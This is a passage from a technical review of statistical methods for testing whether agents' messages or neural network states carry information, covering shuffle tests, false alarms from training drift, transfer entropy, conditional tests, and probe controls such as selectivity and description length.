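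Dividing by an entropy can also make scores hard to compare. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained an aerial observer to guide a ground vehicle with one of four symbols at each step. They divided the mutual information between the symbol and each candidate meaning by the smaller of their two entropies. The score was 0.232 for the part of the arena that held the goal and 0.218 for whether the vehicle already pointed the right way. Chauhan and Bera warn against comparing these scores because the denominator varies with the candidate.

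### Steps that must be repeated for every shuffle

A critic trained on the 400 real pairs may memorise them. If the researcher applies that same critic to shuffled data, it will then score the real pairs higher even if messages and states are unrelated. No shuffle will match the real value, and p will be 1/(S + 1), where S is the number of shuffles. To avoid this, the researcher should either train a new critic on every shuffle, with the same stopping rule, or train one critic on half the rounds and shuffle only the other half, whose pairings the critic has never seen. The second method takes less compute.

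Berrett and Samworth encountered this problem in regression. The errors left over after fitting a line depend on the pairing, so shuffling them does not give exchangeable values. To solve this, they simulate new errors from an assumed distribution and refit the line to each simulated dataset.

Clusters of states need no refitting if the clustering algorithm never used the messages, because shuffling does not change the states. But a researcher who tries 20 clusterings and keeps the one with the highest mutual information must repeat that selection for every shuffle. The same applies to choosing the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour estimate. One version of Berrett and Samworth's test avoids this choice by averaging over 1 to 20 neighbours for both the real and the shuffled data.

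If a sender always emits the same symbol, the estimated mutual information is zero for the real data and for every shuffle. Every shuffle counts as a match, so p is 1. A program that counts only shuffles strictly above the real value finds none and reports the smallest p-value possible. Rounding errors in the last decimal place can have a similar effect by breaking ties. Checking the entropy of the messages before testing avoids this, since a message that never varies has zero entropy and cannot carry information.

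### Testing many layers and symbols

Suppose a researcher tests each of eight symbols against each of 12 layers. If no symbol is related to any layer, about five of the 96 tests will still be significant at the 5% level on average. If the tests were independent of each other, the probability of at least one false positive would be more than 99%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a language model whose weights were random. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions when they didn't correct for the number of tests. The 2025 version ran 300 film-review sentences through the random model and tested many directions of activation in each layer for a correlation with the reviewer's opinion. Some had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after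 correction for the number of tests.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 96 tests, p must be at most 0.05/96, or about 0.00052, which takes at least 1,919 shuffles. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/96, the next smallest with 0.05/95, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

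Shuffling can also correct for the number of tests, often with more power than Bonferroni's correction. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same re-pairing to all the layers and symbols, computes all 96 values, and records only the largest. Any real value that exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant after correction. The earlier proof covers this procedure because the maximum is itself a statistic. The method also accounts for overlap between tests. If all 12 layers held copies of the same activations, the maximum over layers would be no harder to exceed than the value for one layer, but Bonferroni's correction would still divide the significance threshold by 12. Tests with a larger bias or scatter than others will dominate the maximum. To put all the tests on a common scale, the researcher can subtract each test's mean from its values and divide by its standard deviation, computing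 both from the real and shuffled values together.

### An early test on trained agents

Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, used a related test to measure how much game-playing agents rely on memory. They studied networks that were trained on 49 Atari games and chose each action from the last four frames. For each earlier frame, they estimated the conditional mutual information between that frame and the action, given everything more recent. They then repeated the estimate 100 times, each time replacing every action with a random draw from the agent's overall action frequencies. They called memory use significant if the real value was at least as large as the 95th of these 100 values in ascending order. Agents for different games differed sharply in how much they used the earlier frames.

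Drawing new actions lets their frequencies vary slightly, so the exact guarantee for shuffles does not apply. Even if it did, the cut-off would give an error rate of 6/101, or 5.9%. Across three earlier frames in each of 49 games, that rate would produce about nine false alarms if no agent used memory, and Dann and colleagues did not correct for this. The random actions also ignore the current frame. If that frame nearly determines the real action, the random actions vary much more than the real ones, which inflates the comparison values and can hide real memory use. A restricted shuffle addresses this problem by exchanging actions only between similar situations.

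### Small p-values and missed dependences

A p-value depends on the sample size as well as the size of the effect, so a small p-value does not mean a large effect. If the true mutual information in an 8-by-8 table were 0.001 bits, a sample of 40,000 rounds would give a significant result about 99% of the time, although the symbol would remove almost none of the 3 bits of uncertainty. In Chauhan and Bera's experiment, knowing the symbol improved the best guess about the goal's location by 17.6 percentage points. It improved the best guess about the time elapsed by only 1.1 points, but the p-value was still 0.002 after Holm's correction for six candidate meanings.

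A test can also easily miss a real dependence. With 400 rounds, the 8-by-8 test detects a true value of 0.02 bits less than 30% of the time, 0.04 bits about 60% of the time and 0.08 bits about 95% of the time. With 1,600 rounds, it detects 0.02 bits about 95% of the time. Berrett and Samworth prove that, for a wide class of distributions, their test's chance of detecting any fixed amount of information above zero approaches 100% as the sample grows, but we can infer little from this about a sample of 400 rounds.

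Testing a more specific hypothesis also increases power. If all of the 0.04 bits came from an association between two groups of states and two groups of symbols, both chosen in advance, a test on the 2-by-2 table would detect it more than 99% of the time.

In the code with 12,500 synonyms per class, only repeated messages distinguish the real pairs from shuffled ones. About 45% of samples of 400 rounds contain no repeats, so every shuffle matches the real value and p is 1. With one repeated message, about one shuffle in eight still gives both copies the same class, so p is about 0.12. The test therefore needs at least two repeats to detect this perfect code, and would miss it about 80% of the time.

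The choice of statistic also matters. Chauhan and Bera found that the code improved the best guess about whether the vehicle already pointed the right way by only 0.3 points, which was not significant, and concluded that the code carried no information about this property. But a symbol can be informative without changing the best guess, for example by raising the probability of the rarer outcome from 10% to 40%. Their mutual information score of 0.218 for this property suggests that the conclusion is too strong.

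An upper limit is more useful than just "not significant". If the running example had given 0.09 bits, exactly the shuffled mean, a true value of up to about 0.04 bits would still be compatible with the data at the 95% level. Chauhan and Bera report such limits for task success. When two robot arms carried a bar to a target that only one could see, a learned code raised the success rate by 6.8 percentage points over silence, with a p-value of 0.40. The 95% upper limit on this gain was 20.2 points, so the learned code may have helped somewhat, but the data rule out a gain as large as the 44.1 points from a hand-designed code with the same four symbols.

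## When does shuffling itself give a false alarm?

A free shuffle can move a message to any round, so it gives a valid test only if the rounds are exchangeable. Training breaks this condition because agents behave differently at the start and at the end. Suppose a sender uses symbol 1 in 90% of the first 200 rounds and in 10% of the last 200. A receiver that never gets the messages happens to be in state B in 90% of the first 200 rounds and in 10% of the last 200. Within each half, symbols and states are independent, but the expected counts for all 400 rounds look very different from independence:

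| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol 0 | 164 | 36 |
| Symbol 1 | 36 | 164 |

The plug-in estimate for this table is 0.32 bits. Free shuffles put about 100 pairs in each cell, and only one in twenty gives more than 0.007 bits, so p takes its smallest possible value. The pooled dependence is real, because the symbol helps predict when the round took place and the time predicts the state, but it is not evidence of a connection between the agents. A restricted shuffle that re-pairs rounds only within each half keeps about 164 pairs in each of the large cells. Its estimates are also about 0.32 bits, so the original estimate no longer stands out.

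A free shuffle can give a false alarm even when neither series has a steady trend. Suppose two unconnected series each take the value 0 or 1, set by a new coin flip every 100 rounds. Over 400 rounds, each series has only four independent flips. In 172 of the 256 equally likely combinations, or 67%, the pooled table is so far from independence that a free shuffle gives a false alarm. The cause is autocorrelation, the dependence of a series on its own earlier values.

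### Nonsense correlations

The statistician Udny Yule described this problem in 1926 and called the results "nonsense correlations". One of his examples linked mortality rates to the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. In *Spurious regressions in econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of independent random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A standard regression test at the 5% level found a relationship in 76% of the pairs.

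More data makes false alarms more frequent. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, studied distance correlation, which, like mutual information, is zero only for independent variables. With 100 observations per walk, a free-shuffle test gave a false alarm for 94% of independent pairs. With 500 or 2,000 observations, it did so for all 300 pairs they tried. They also proved that the false-alarm rate approaches 100% as the walks get longer, at any significance level. When they tested the steps instead of the walks, the rate was about 5%. But testing the steps answers a different question, namely whether changes in one series go with changes in the other.

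Meijer compared about 40,000 mouse neurons with cryptocurrency prices and found a significant correlation for about 70% of them. About 35% were still significant after Bonferroni correction for the number of tests, because the correction assumes that each p-value is valid.

Testing on held-out data does not solve the problem either. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated behaviour over 200 trials. A model that predicted the behaviour from the neurons beat a baseline on randomly chosen held-out trials in every simulation. When the held-out trials formed continuous blocks, the model still beat the baseline in 54% of simulations for a behaviour that switched between two values and in 92% for one that drifted. A slow trend learned from some trials also holds for nearby trials. A critic's high score on held-out rounds of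 a drifting recording is therefore weak evidence of communication.

A circular shift is meant to preserve autocorrelation by moving one series in time and wrapping its end round to its start. The wrapped series usually has a jump where the old end meets the old start, so it differs from any series the system would produce. Harris found many false alarms with this method. His linear shift avoids the jump by comparing a central segment of one series with equally long segments of the other, starting up to N steps earlier or later. With N = 19, the association is significant at the 5% level if it is stronger in the unshifted pair than in all 38 shifted pairs. This test gave false alarms in under 3% of his simulations. It is valid if one of the series is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on absolute time, but during training both messages and states usually change with absolute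 time.

### Transfer entropy

The most direct evidence on drift in trained agents comes from a study of transfer entropy, which Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced. It measures how much the past of one series, Y, helps to predict the next value of another, X, beyond what X's own past predicts. In its simplest form, with one step of history,

T(Y→X) = H(Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ, Yₜ) = I(Xₜ₊₁; Yₜ | Xₜ).

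Suppose two agents alternate between the same two actions in step. The mutual information between their actions is one bit, but the transfer entropy is zero in both directions because each agent's last action already determines its next one. Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy can differ between the two directions.

Transfer entropy measures only prediction. In Schreiber's recording of a sleeping patient, it was larger from heart rate to breathing than the other way, but he noted that both could be responding to some other trigger. *Information Flows?* (2015) also argues that transfer entropy does not measure a flow from Y to X, because it attributes to Y effects that depend on X and Y jointly. For example, suppose Y acts by coin flip, and X's next action is 1 exactly when the last actions of X and Y differ. The transfer entropy from Y to X is one bit, although Y's last action alone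 gives no information about X's next one.

*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) states that the usual definition also assumes stationary series. Agents in training violate that assumption.

### Agents that never met

In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) measured transfer entropy between series of actions, not messages. Their agents learned by trial and error over 12,000 rounds of either a social dilemma, in which players choose whether to contribute to a common good, or a race, in which the payoff depends on how many players arrive together. They acted entirely at random at first, and the share of random actions fell to 2% by round 7,823.

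The researchers paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. They tested 2,000 such pairs per game with 200 free shuffles each. At the 5% level, the test falsely detected influence in 100% of the pairs from the social dilemma and 99.95% of those from the race.

The explanation is the same as in the 400-round example. One agent's action indicates how far training has advanced, which helps predict the other agent's next action. Shuffling the first agent's series removes this information. Conditioning on the second agent's last action does not help much, because a single binary action carries little information about the stage of training.

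Further experiments support this explanation. The false-alarm rate stayed at 100% when each agent reduced its random actions at its own rate, so the two agents need not change in step. Holding the share of random actions at 2% from the start lowered the false-alarm rate to 23.5%, which is still above 5%, probably because learning also changes behaviour. Papadopoulos and Psannis then replaced the agents with random binary series. When the probability of a 1 fell from 0.50 to about 0.02, the test flagged all 2,000 pairs. When the probability was constant and gave the same overall share of 1s, the test flagged 5.8%.

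They also repeated the test on agents, using ordinary mutual information, and it flagged all 400 pairs. Messages and internal states recorded during training should be just as vulnerable, because the artefact requires only two quantities that change over time.

### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedy is to drop the early part of training and analyse only the last 4,000 rounds. Another is to keep all the rounds, divide them into 32 blocks of 375 consecutive rounds, and shuffle only within each block, so that each shuffled series keeps its slow drift. A third also shuffles within blocks, but adds the block number to the conditioning variables of the transfer entropy. The table shows the percentage of unconnected pairs that each procedure flagged. A dash marks combinations with no reported result.

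| Procedure | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners | Race, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shuffle, all rounds | 100% | – | 99.95% |
| Circular shift, all rounds | 100% | – | 98.2% |
| Free shuffle, last 4,000 rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Condition on block, shuffle within blocks | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

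Circular shifts fail because they move early actions to late rounds, so the two drifts no longer line up. Dropping the early rounds works only if behaviour has settled by the end of them. In the race, 57% of the late series passed a standard test for stationarity, compared with 96% in the one-learner dilemma.

None of the remedies fixed the high false-alarm rate in the social dilemma with four learners. Papadopoulos and Psannis added this case because their original comparison had changed both the game and the number of learners, and the number of learners turned out to explain most of the difference between the games. They did not identify what keeps the false-alarm rate high. A restricted shuffle that worked for one system may therefore not be valid for a similar one. A researcher can check by pairing messages from one run with states from another and counting how often the test flags them.

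Blocks must also be short enough for behaviour to be nearly constant within each one. In a smaller experiment on the one-learner dilemma, using four blocks still gave a false alarm rate of 78%, while every number of blocks tried from 16 to 256 gave a rate close to 5%. For artificial series that changed quickly, shuffling within blocks gave a false alarm for 31.75% of pairs.

A test with a low false-alarm rate is useful only if it can still find real links. To measure this, Papadopoulos and Psannis took unconnected pairs from the one-learner dilemma and replaced 4% of one agent's actions with copies of the other's previous action. Shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of these links, conditioning on the block detected 58.0%, and using only the late rounds detected 48.5%. A free shuffle of all the rounds flagged 100% of pairs, with or without a link, so it could not distinguish between them.

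Shuffling within blocks is less suitable for detecting slow influences. In another experiment, an agent ignored everything it observed and contributed less and less often during training. Its actions could influence the learners through the number of contributors, which all players saw after each round. Testing only the late rounds detected this influence in 57.5% of pairs, while shuffling within blocks detected it in 43.2%. The influence came largely from the agent's slow decline in contributions, which every within-block shuffle preserves, so the test attributes much of the real influence to chance.

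### What to shuffle when observations come in groups

Many observations from one text, episode or training run have the same problem as consecutive rounds. If 400 pairs come from 20 texts and both variables depend mainly on the text, the sample is closer to 20 observations than to 400. Every way of shuffling builds in assumptions about the null hypothesis, as *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out, although researchers often describe permutation tests as free of assumptions. How to shuffle therefore depends on the claim the researcher wants to test.

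| Data | What to shuffle | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from many texts | Whole message sequences between texts | The messages in a text are unrelated to the states recorded with it |
| Tokens from many texts | Tokens within each text | No link remains once the text is known |
| Steps from many episodes | Whole episodes, with steps in order | No link remains beyond the time course that all episodes share |
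| Steps from many episodes | Whole episodes with the same map or task | No link remains beyond the time course and the map or task |
| Pairs from several training seeds | Episodes within each seed | These particular agents have no link |
| Pairs from several training seeds | Whole seeds, tested on the same inputs | No link between partners remains beyond their shared inputs |

*The Gaussian-Linear Hidden Markov model* describes the same choice for brain recordings. Its software (2023) can shuffle trials within each session, or swap whole sessions while keeping their trials in order.

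Shuffling tokens within a text keeps differences between texts from affecting the comparison, but it assumes that the tokens are exchangeable. Neighbouring tokens are usually related, and the topic may change halfway through, so shuffling within shorter stretches is safer. Exchanging whole sequences preserves the relations between tokens, but the sequences must have equal length and the texts must be exchangeable. If the collection mixes recipes and contracts, the researcher can exchange sequences only between texts of the same type, which tests for a link that the type of text doesn't explain.

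In an episode, a sender may tend to use one symbol early and another late, while the receiver's state also changes as it approaches its goal. Exchanging whole episodes pairs step 5 of one episode with step 5 of another, so the shuffled data keep this shared pattern. Shuffling the steps freely would destroy the pattern and could make it look like communication.

A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so different seeds give different agents. A thousand rounds from one seed can establish a link between two particular agents, but they are weak evidence of how often the training method produces one. For a claim about the method, each seed counts as one observation. Independently trained pairs usually use symbols differently, so a researcher should estimate the mutual information separately for each seed and add the estimates, not pool the symbols in one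 table. Harris's session test adds estimates this way and compares the sum for matched sessions with the sums for all other pairings. Three seeds allow only six pairings, so p cannot be below 1/6. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings.

The safest design uses variables that the experimenter randomises. If a program draws the sender's targets by a known random rule, a researcher can keep the recorded messages and draw new target sequences by the same rule. If the targets do not affect the messages, the real sequence is one more such draw. Harris calls each new sequence a pseudosession. The test remains valid even if targets persist for many rounds and messages drift, because each new sequence has the same kind of persistence. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recommends randomising as many variables as possible for this reason. Researchers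 cannot generate pseudosessions for variables that the experimenter does not randomise, such as the receiver's state.

### Common causes and mediators

Even a valid test can detect a dependence that does not come from communication. Harris gives the example of an animal whose performance and neural recording quality both decline over several sessions. A test that exchanges whole sessions could then detect a link between behaviour and neurons because both depend on the session's date.

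If a sender and a receiver see the same picture, the picture can affect both the message and the receiver's state. A conditional test asks whether a link remains once the picture is known, with the null hypothesis

I(M;S|Z) = 0,

where Z is the picture. If Z has a few values, the researcher can group the rounds by value, shuffle only within each group, and compare the real conditional mutual information with the shuffled values. The 400-round example has the same structure, with the half of the recording as Z.

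Conditioning on Z is a mistake if Z is a mediator, a variable through which the message affects the state. Suppose a sender's symbol goes to a relay, and the receiver sees only what the relay displays. Once the display is known, the symbol gives no further information about the receiver's state, so the conditional mutual information is zero even if communication works perfectly. A common cause and a mediator can therefore give the same probabilities for M, Z and S. A larger sample can't tell them apart, so the researcher has to know how the system works or change part of it.

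Some variables have both roles. In the social dilemma, each learner saw only the number of players who had contributed in the previous round. One learner's action could influence another through this number, so conditioning on it would hide a real influence. But the number was also an input to both learners, so without conditioning, a positive result could come from that shared input. Papadopoulos and Psannis therefore relied on the artificially injected links to measure sensitivity.

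Conditioning can also create a dependence. Suppose two agents choose between two actions by independent coin flips and earn a reward when their choices match. Their actions have zero mutual information across all rounds, but one bit among the rewarded rounds, where each action determines the other. Analysing only successful episodes can therefore make unconnected agents seem to communicate.

### The limit of conditional tests

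Grouping by Z is not possible if Z is continuous, such as the brightness of a picture or a vector of activations, because no two rounds have exactly the same value. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this problem has no general solution. Suppose a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous Z has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which they are. Then its probability of detecting a dependence is also at most 5%, for every distribution in which they are dependent and for every sample size. The test is therefore no better than reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time. The theorem still applies if X is a symbol from a small alphabet, as long as Z is continuous.

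Informally, suppose X and Y are dependent given Z, and someone alters distant decimal places of Z so that they encode X by a secret rule. The altered Z completely determines X, so X and Y are independent given the altered Z. To anyone who doesn't know the rule, a finite sample looks much as it did before, so a test that must avoid false alarms under every such rule cannot report the original dependence either. Ordinary independence tests avoid this problem because freely shuffling independent observations controls false alarms for every distribution.

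A useful conditional test must therefore rule out some distributions in advance. Shuffling among rounds with similar values of Z assumes that X and Y barely change with Z within each group. Shuffling within blocks of training time relies on the same assumption, which is why it failed for series that changed quickly.

Shah and Peters propose a test that instead assumes accurate regressions. For single numbers X and Y, it predicts each from Z by regression and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level if, for example, the mean squared errors in estimating the true averages of X and Y given Z both shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The test misses any dependence that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated.

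Replacing the correlation with mutual information would detect more kinds of dependence but could give false alarms. Shah and Peters describe a case in which X and Y are each Z multiplied by separate random noise. X and Y are independent given Z, and the best prediction of each from Z is zero. But both prediction errors tend to be large when Z is far from zero, so the size of one helps predict the size of the other. A test of mutual information between the errors would detect this shared dependence on Z and wrongly indicate a direct link between X and Y.

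Conditional testing is also possible if the researcher knows the distribution of X given Z. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, use this knowledge to build exact tests for experiments in which the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions. The distribution is also known when a language model samples its tokens, because the software computes the probability of every possible next token from the context. A researcher could choose one token in each text, redraw it many times from those probabilities, and compare the real and redrawn tokens with the receiver's state recorded just after the real token arrived. If that state depends only on the context and not on which token the sender drew, the real token is statistically indistinguishable from the redraws, even though the context is far too complex to sort into groups.

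## What does a trained probe reveal, and what do random labels control for?

A shuffle test can show that a state and a feature are related. Researchers who study language models usually also want to know how well the state predicts the feature, which they measure by training a probe on labelled examples. A high score may reflect information in the state or what the probe memorised from those examples.

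### From a probe's loss to mutual information

Suppose a probe reads a state s and gives a probability q(f|s) to each value f of a feature F, such as the location a sender is heading for. Its expected cross-entropy is the average of −log q(f|s) over real pairs of feature and state. If p(f|s) is the true probability, then

−log q(f|s) = −log p(f|s) + log [p(f|s) / q(f|s)].

The first term on the right averages to the conditional entropy H(F|S). The second averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the probe's, which is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(F|S), and

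H(F) − cross-entropy ≤ H(F) − H(F|S) = I(F;S).

The bound is lower than the mutual information by exactly the average divergence. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter bound.

In the two-by-two table at the start, the symbol matches the state four times in five. A probe that gives the likelier state a probability of 80% has a cross-entropy of 0.722 bits. Subtracting this from the state's 1 bit of entropy gives 0.278 bits, the exact mutual information. A probe that makes the same guesses with 99.9% confidence is right just as often, but its cross-entropy is 1.99 bits, so the lower bound it gives is negative and therefore uninformative.

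Such overconfidence occurs in practice. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports probes that predicted the answers to four-choice questions from the activations of five variants of a vision-language model. All five probes were over 25 percentage points more accurate on the real answers than on random ones. But three had a higher cross-entropy than a predictor that ignored the activations, so their bound was zero. The highest bound of the five was 0.15 nats.

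Researchers need to evaluate a probe, like a critic, on data it has not seen. A linear probe on 64 activations can generally fit any labels for up to 65 states, because it has 65 adjustable numbers for each class. With 65 rounds and eight random labels, its training loss can fall to zero, and the formula then returns the full entropy of the labels, close to 3 bits. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports 591 probes that ranked the right answer among their top ten for at least 95% of training examples. Of these, 426 did so for less than 10% of test examples.

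### What a layer adds to its input

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to probing. A language model computes its activations from the sentence, and processing cannot add information, so the activations contain no more information about a word's grammatical role than the sentence does. They also contain no less if no two sentences produce identical activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers. The amount of information about the grammatical role is then the same whatever the network has learned, so a difference in probe scores between two such networks can only reflect how easily a probe extracts that information.

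One response is to measure how much a state adds to something simpler. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with a representation of the word alone. The difference in information is the conditional mutual information between the label and the state, given the word. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the estimates for BERT were higher in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, they were higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%. A probe that does well on parts of speech may therefore show little more than that the state identifies the word. (Because the estimated difference comes from two imperfect probes, it can be negative even though the true difference cannot.)

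Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made ease of extraction precise by fixing the set of predictors, V, that an observer may use. Their V-information, or usable information, is

I_V(S→F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F|S).

H_V(F) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach without the state, and H_V(F|S) is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(F) − H_V(F|S) is ordinary mutual information.

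Suppose two activations are independent coin flips and the label is whether they differ. The pair has one bit of mutual information with the label. A linear probe on the two activations can do no better than guess, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If a neuron in the next layer computes whether the two activations differ, the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same. In an example from Xu and colleagues, decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the sender's plans but makes those plans far easier to predict.

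Usable information can also differ between the two directions, because predicting a label from a state may be easier than predicting the state from the label. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases. If the right label has a probability of 1/8 without the message and 1/2 with it, the message provides 2 bits of usable information. If the message instead lowers the probability from 1/8 to 1/16, it provides −1 bit.

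A probe's held-out result is a lower bound on both the usable information for its type of probe and the mutual information, and is usually much closer to the usable information. Xu and colleagues proved that if the log-probabilities are bounded, the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. The error is larger for more complex sets of predictors, which can overfit. A result of zero from a linear probe is therefore good evidence that no linear predictor can use the state, but weak evidence that the information is absent.

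### One fixed random label for each word

A probe can label words in held-out data correctly by memorising, because most words in a test set also occur in the training set. For example, a probe that has learned to recognise "the" and label it a determiner will also label it correctly in new sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could memorise in this way.

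They assigned each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "dog" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, every "dog" in the training and test data had that tag, whatever its role in the sentence. The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018.

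| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Much more of the larger probe's accuracy on the real tags could therefore come from memorising words. Shrinking the hidden layers barely reduced accuracy on the real tags and made memorising harder. Dropout, which is commonly used to limit overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not help. With dropout, the selectivity of the probe with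 two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

Shuffling labels example by example is a different control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. One "dog" may then be labelled a verb and the next an adjective, so memorising words does not help on the test set. A linear probe and a very large one will both score near chance, however much they can memorise. This control can reveal procedural mistakes, such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it cannot show whether a probe succeeds by recognising words. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, which covers both procedures. A report of "random labels" should therefore say whether the same item always gets the same label.

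A control task's informativeness depends on the number of items and on whether the test items also appear in training. In a game with only eight objects, a probe has just eight random labels to memorise and will probably get nearly all of them right, so selectivity will be near zero even if the state represents the objects' real properties. If no test word occurs in the training set, memorised labels don't help, and control accuracy is near chance for any probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are therefore unsuitable for its character-counting probes, which it tests only on new words.

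Random labels also cannot reveal when a probe relies on a superficial feature that correlates with the real label. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training, also requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of questions the probe separates. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence that the model recognises the questions.

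### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Selectivity assumes that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. The table shows accuracy on real tags, and accuracy on random tags with GPT-2's trained weights and with random weights.

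| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |

As the last two columns show, all three methods predicted random tags much better on the trained network than on the one with random weights, presumably because trained activations make words easier to identify. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on the representation as well as on what the method can memorise, and a good representation of words can lower selectivity. The prefix had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on trained GPT-2, although it learned almost nothing when the weights were random. The methods also read different activations, since the linear probe used only the last layer and the multilayer probe used a mixture of layers.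 Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes that read the same states.

Differences in selectivity between layers are hard to interpret for the same reason. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for two properties of a word's place in the grammatical structure, because the random labels depended only on the word and the real ones depended on context. Negative selectivity therefore does not show that a state lacks the property.

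### Counting the cost of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the states. If both sides had the trained probe, the cost would be its total cross-entropy in bits. Since the receiver doesn't have it, the cost must also include learning the probe. Their simpler method, the online code, works as follows:

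1. Send the first block of labels with no probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far. The receiver can train an identical one from the same data.
3. Use that probe to encode the next block, at a cost of −log₂ q bits for each label, where q is the probability it gave to the right one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every label has been sent.

Suppose a researcher has 400 rounds with eight equally common locations and sends the location labels in blocks of 50, 50, 100 and 200. If the blocks take 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 bits per label, the total is 150 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 450 bits, against 1,200 bits with no probe. This saves 1.875 bits per round. The last probe alone, with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, would give a bound of 2.5 bits. The difference comes from the extra bits needed for earlier blocks, while the probe was still learning. If a probe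 could learn the same rule from another state after 50 rounds, the code would be much shorter, even if the final accuracy were no higher. The probe is never trained on the block it encodes, so memorising earlier labels does not shorten the code unless it helps predict new ones.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with about 950,000 words and a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was only modestly higher for real tags (97.5%) than for random ones (91.9%), but the code took 96,000 bits for real tags and 515,000 for random ones, or about 0.10 and 0.54 bits per word. Their other method, which sends a compressed probe along with the labels, took 85,000 and 470,000 bits. Code lengths were stable across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy was not.

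For the input layer, below ELMo's first layer, accuracy and description length rank the two tasks in opposite order of difficulty. Accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity was negative, but the real tags had the shorter code (173,000 bits against 302,000). Description length can also be used to compare the two upper layers without a control task. The real tags took 96,000 bits to encode from the first layer and 115,000 from the second, so parts of speech were easier to learn from the first, despite its lower selectivity. But code lengths depend on the amount of data and the training procedure, so researchers should compare them only when both are the same.

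### Controls for position and sequence

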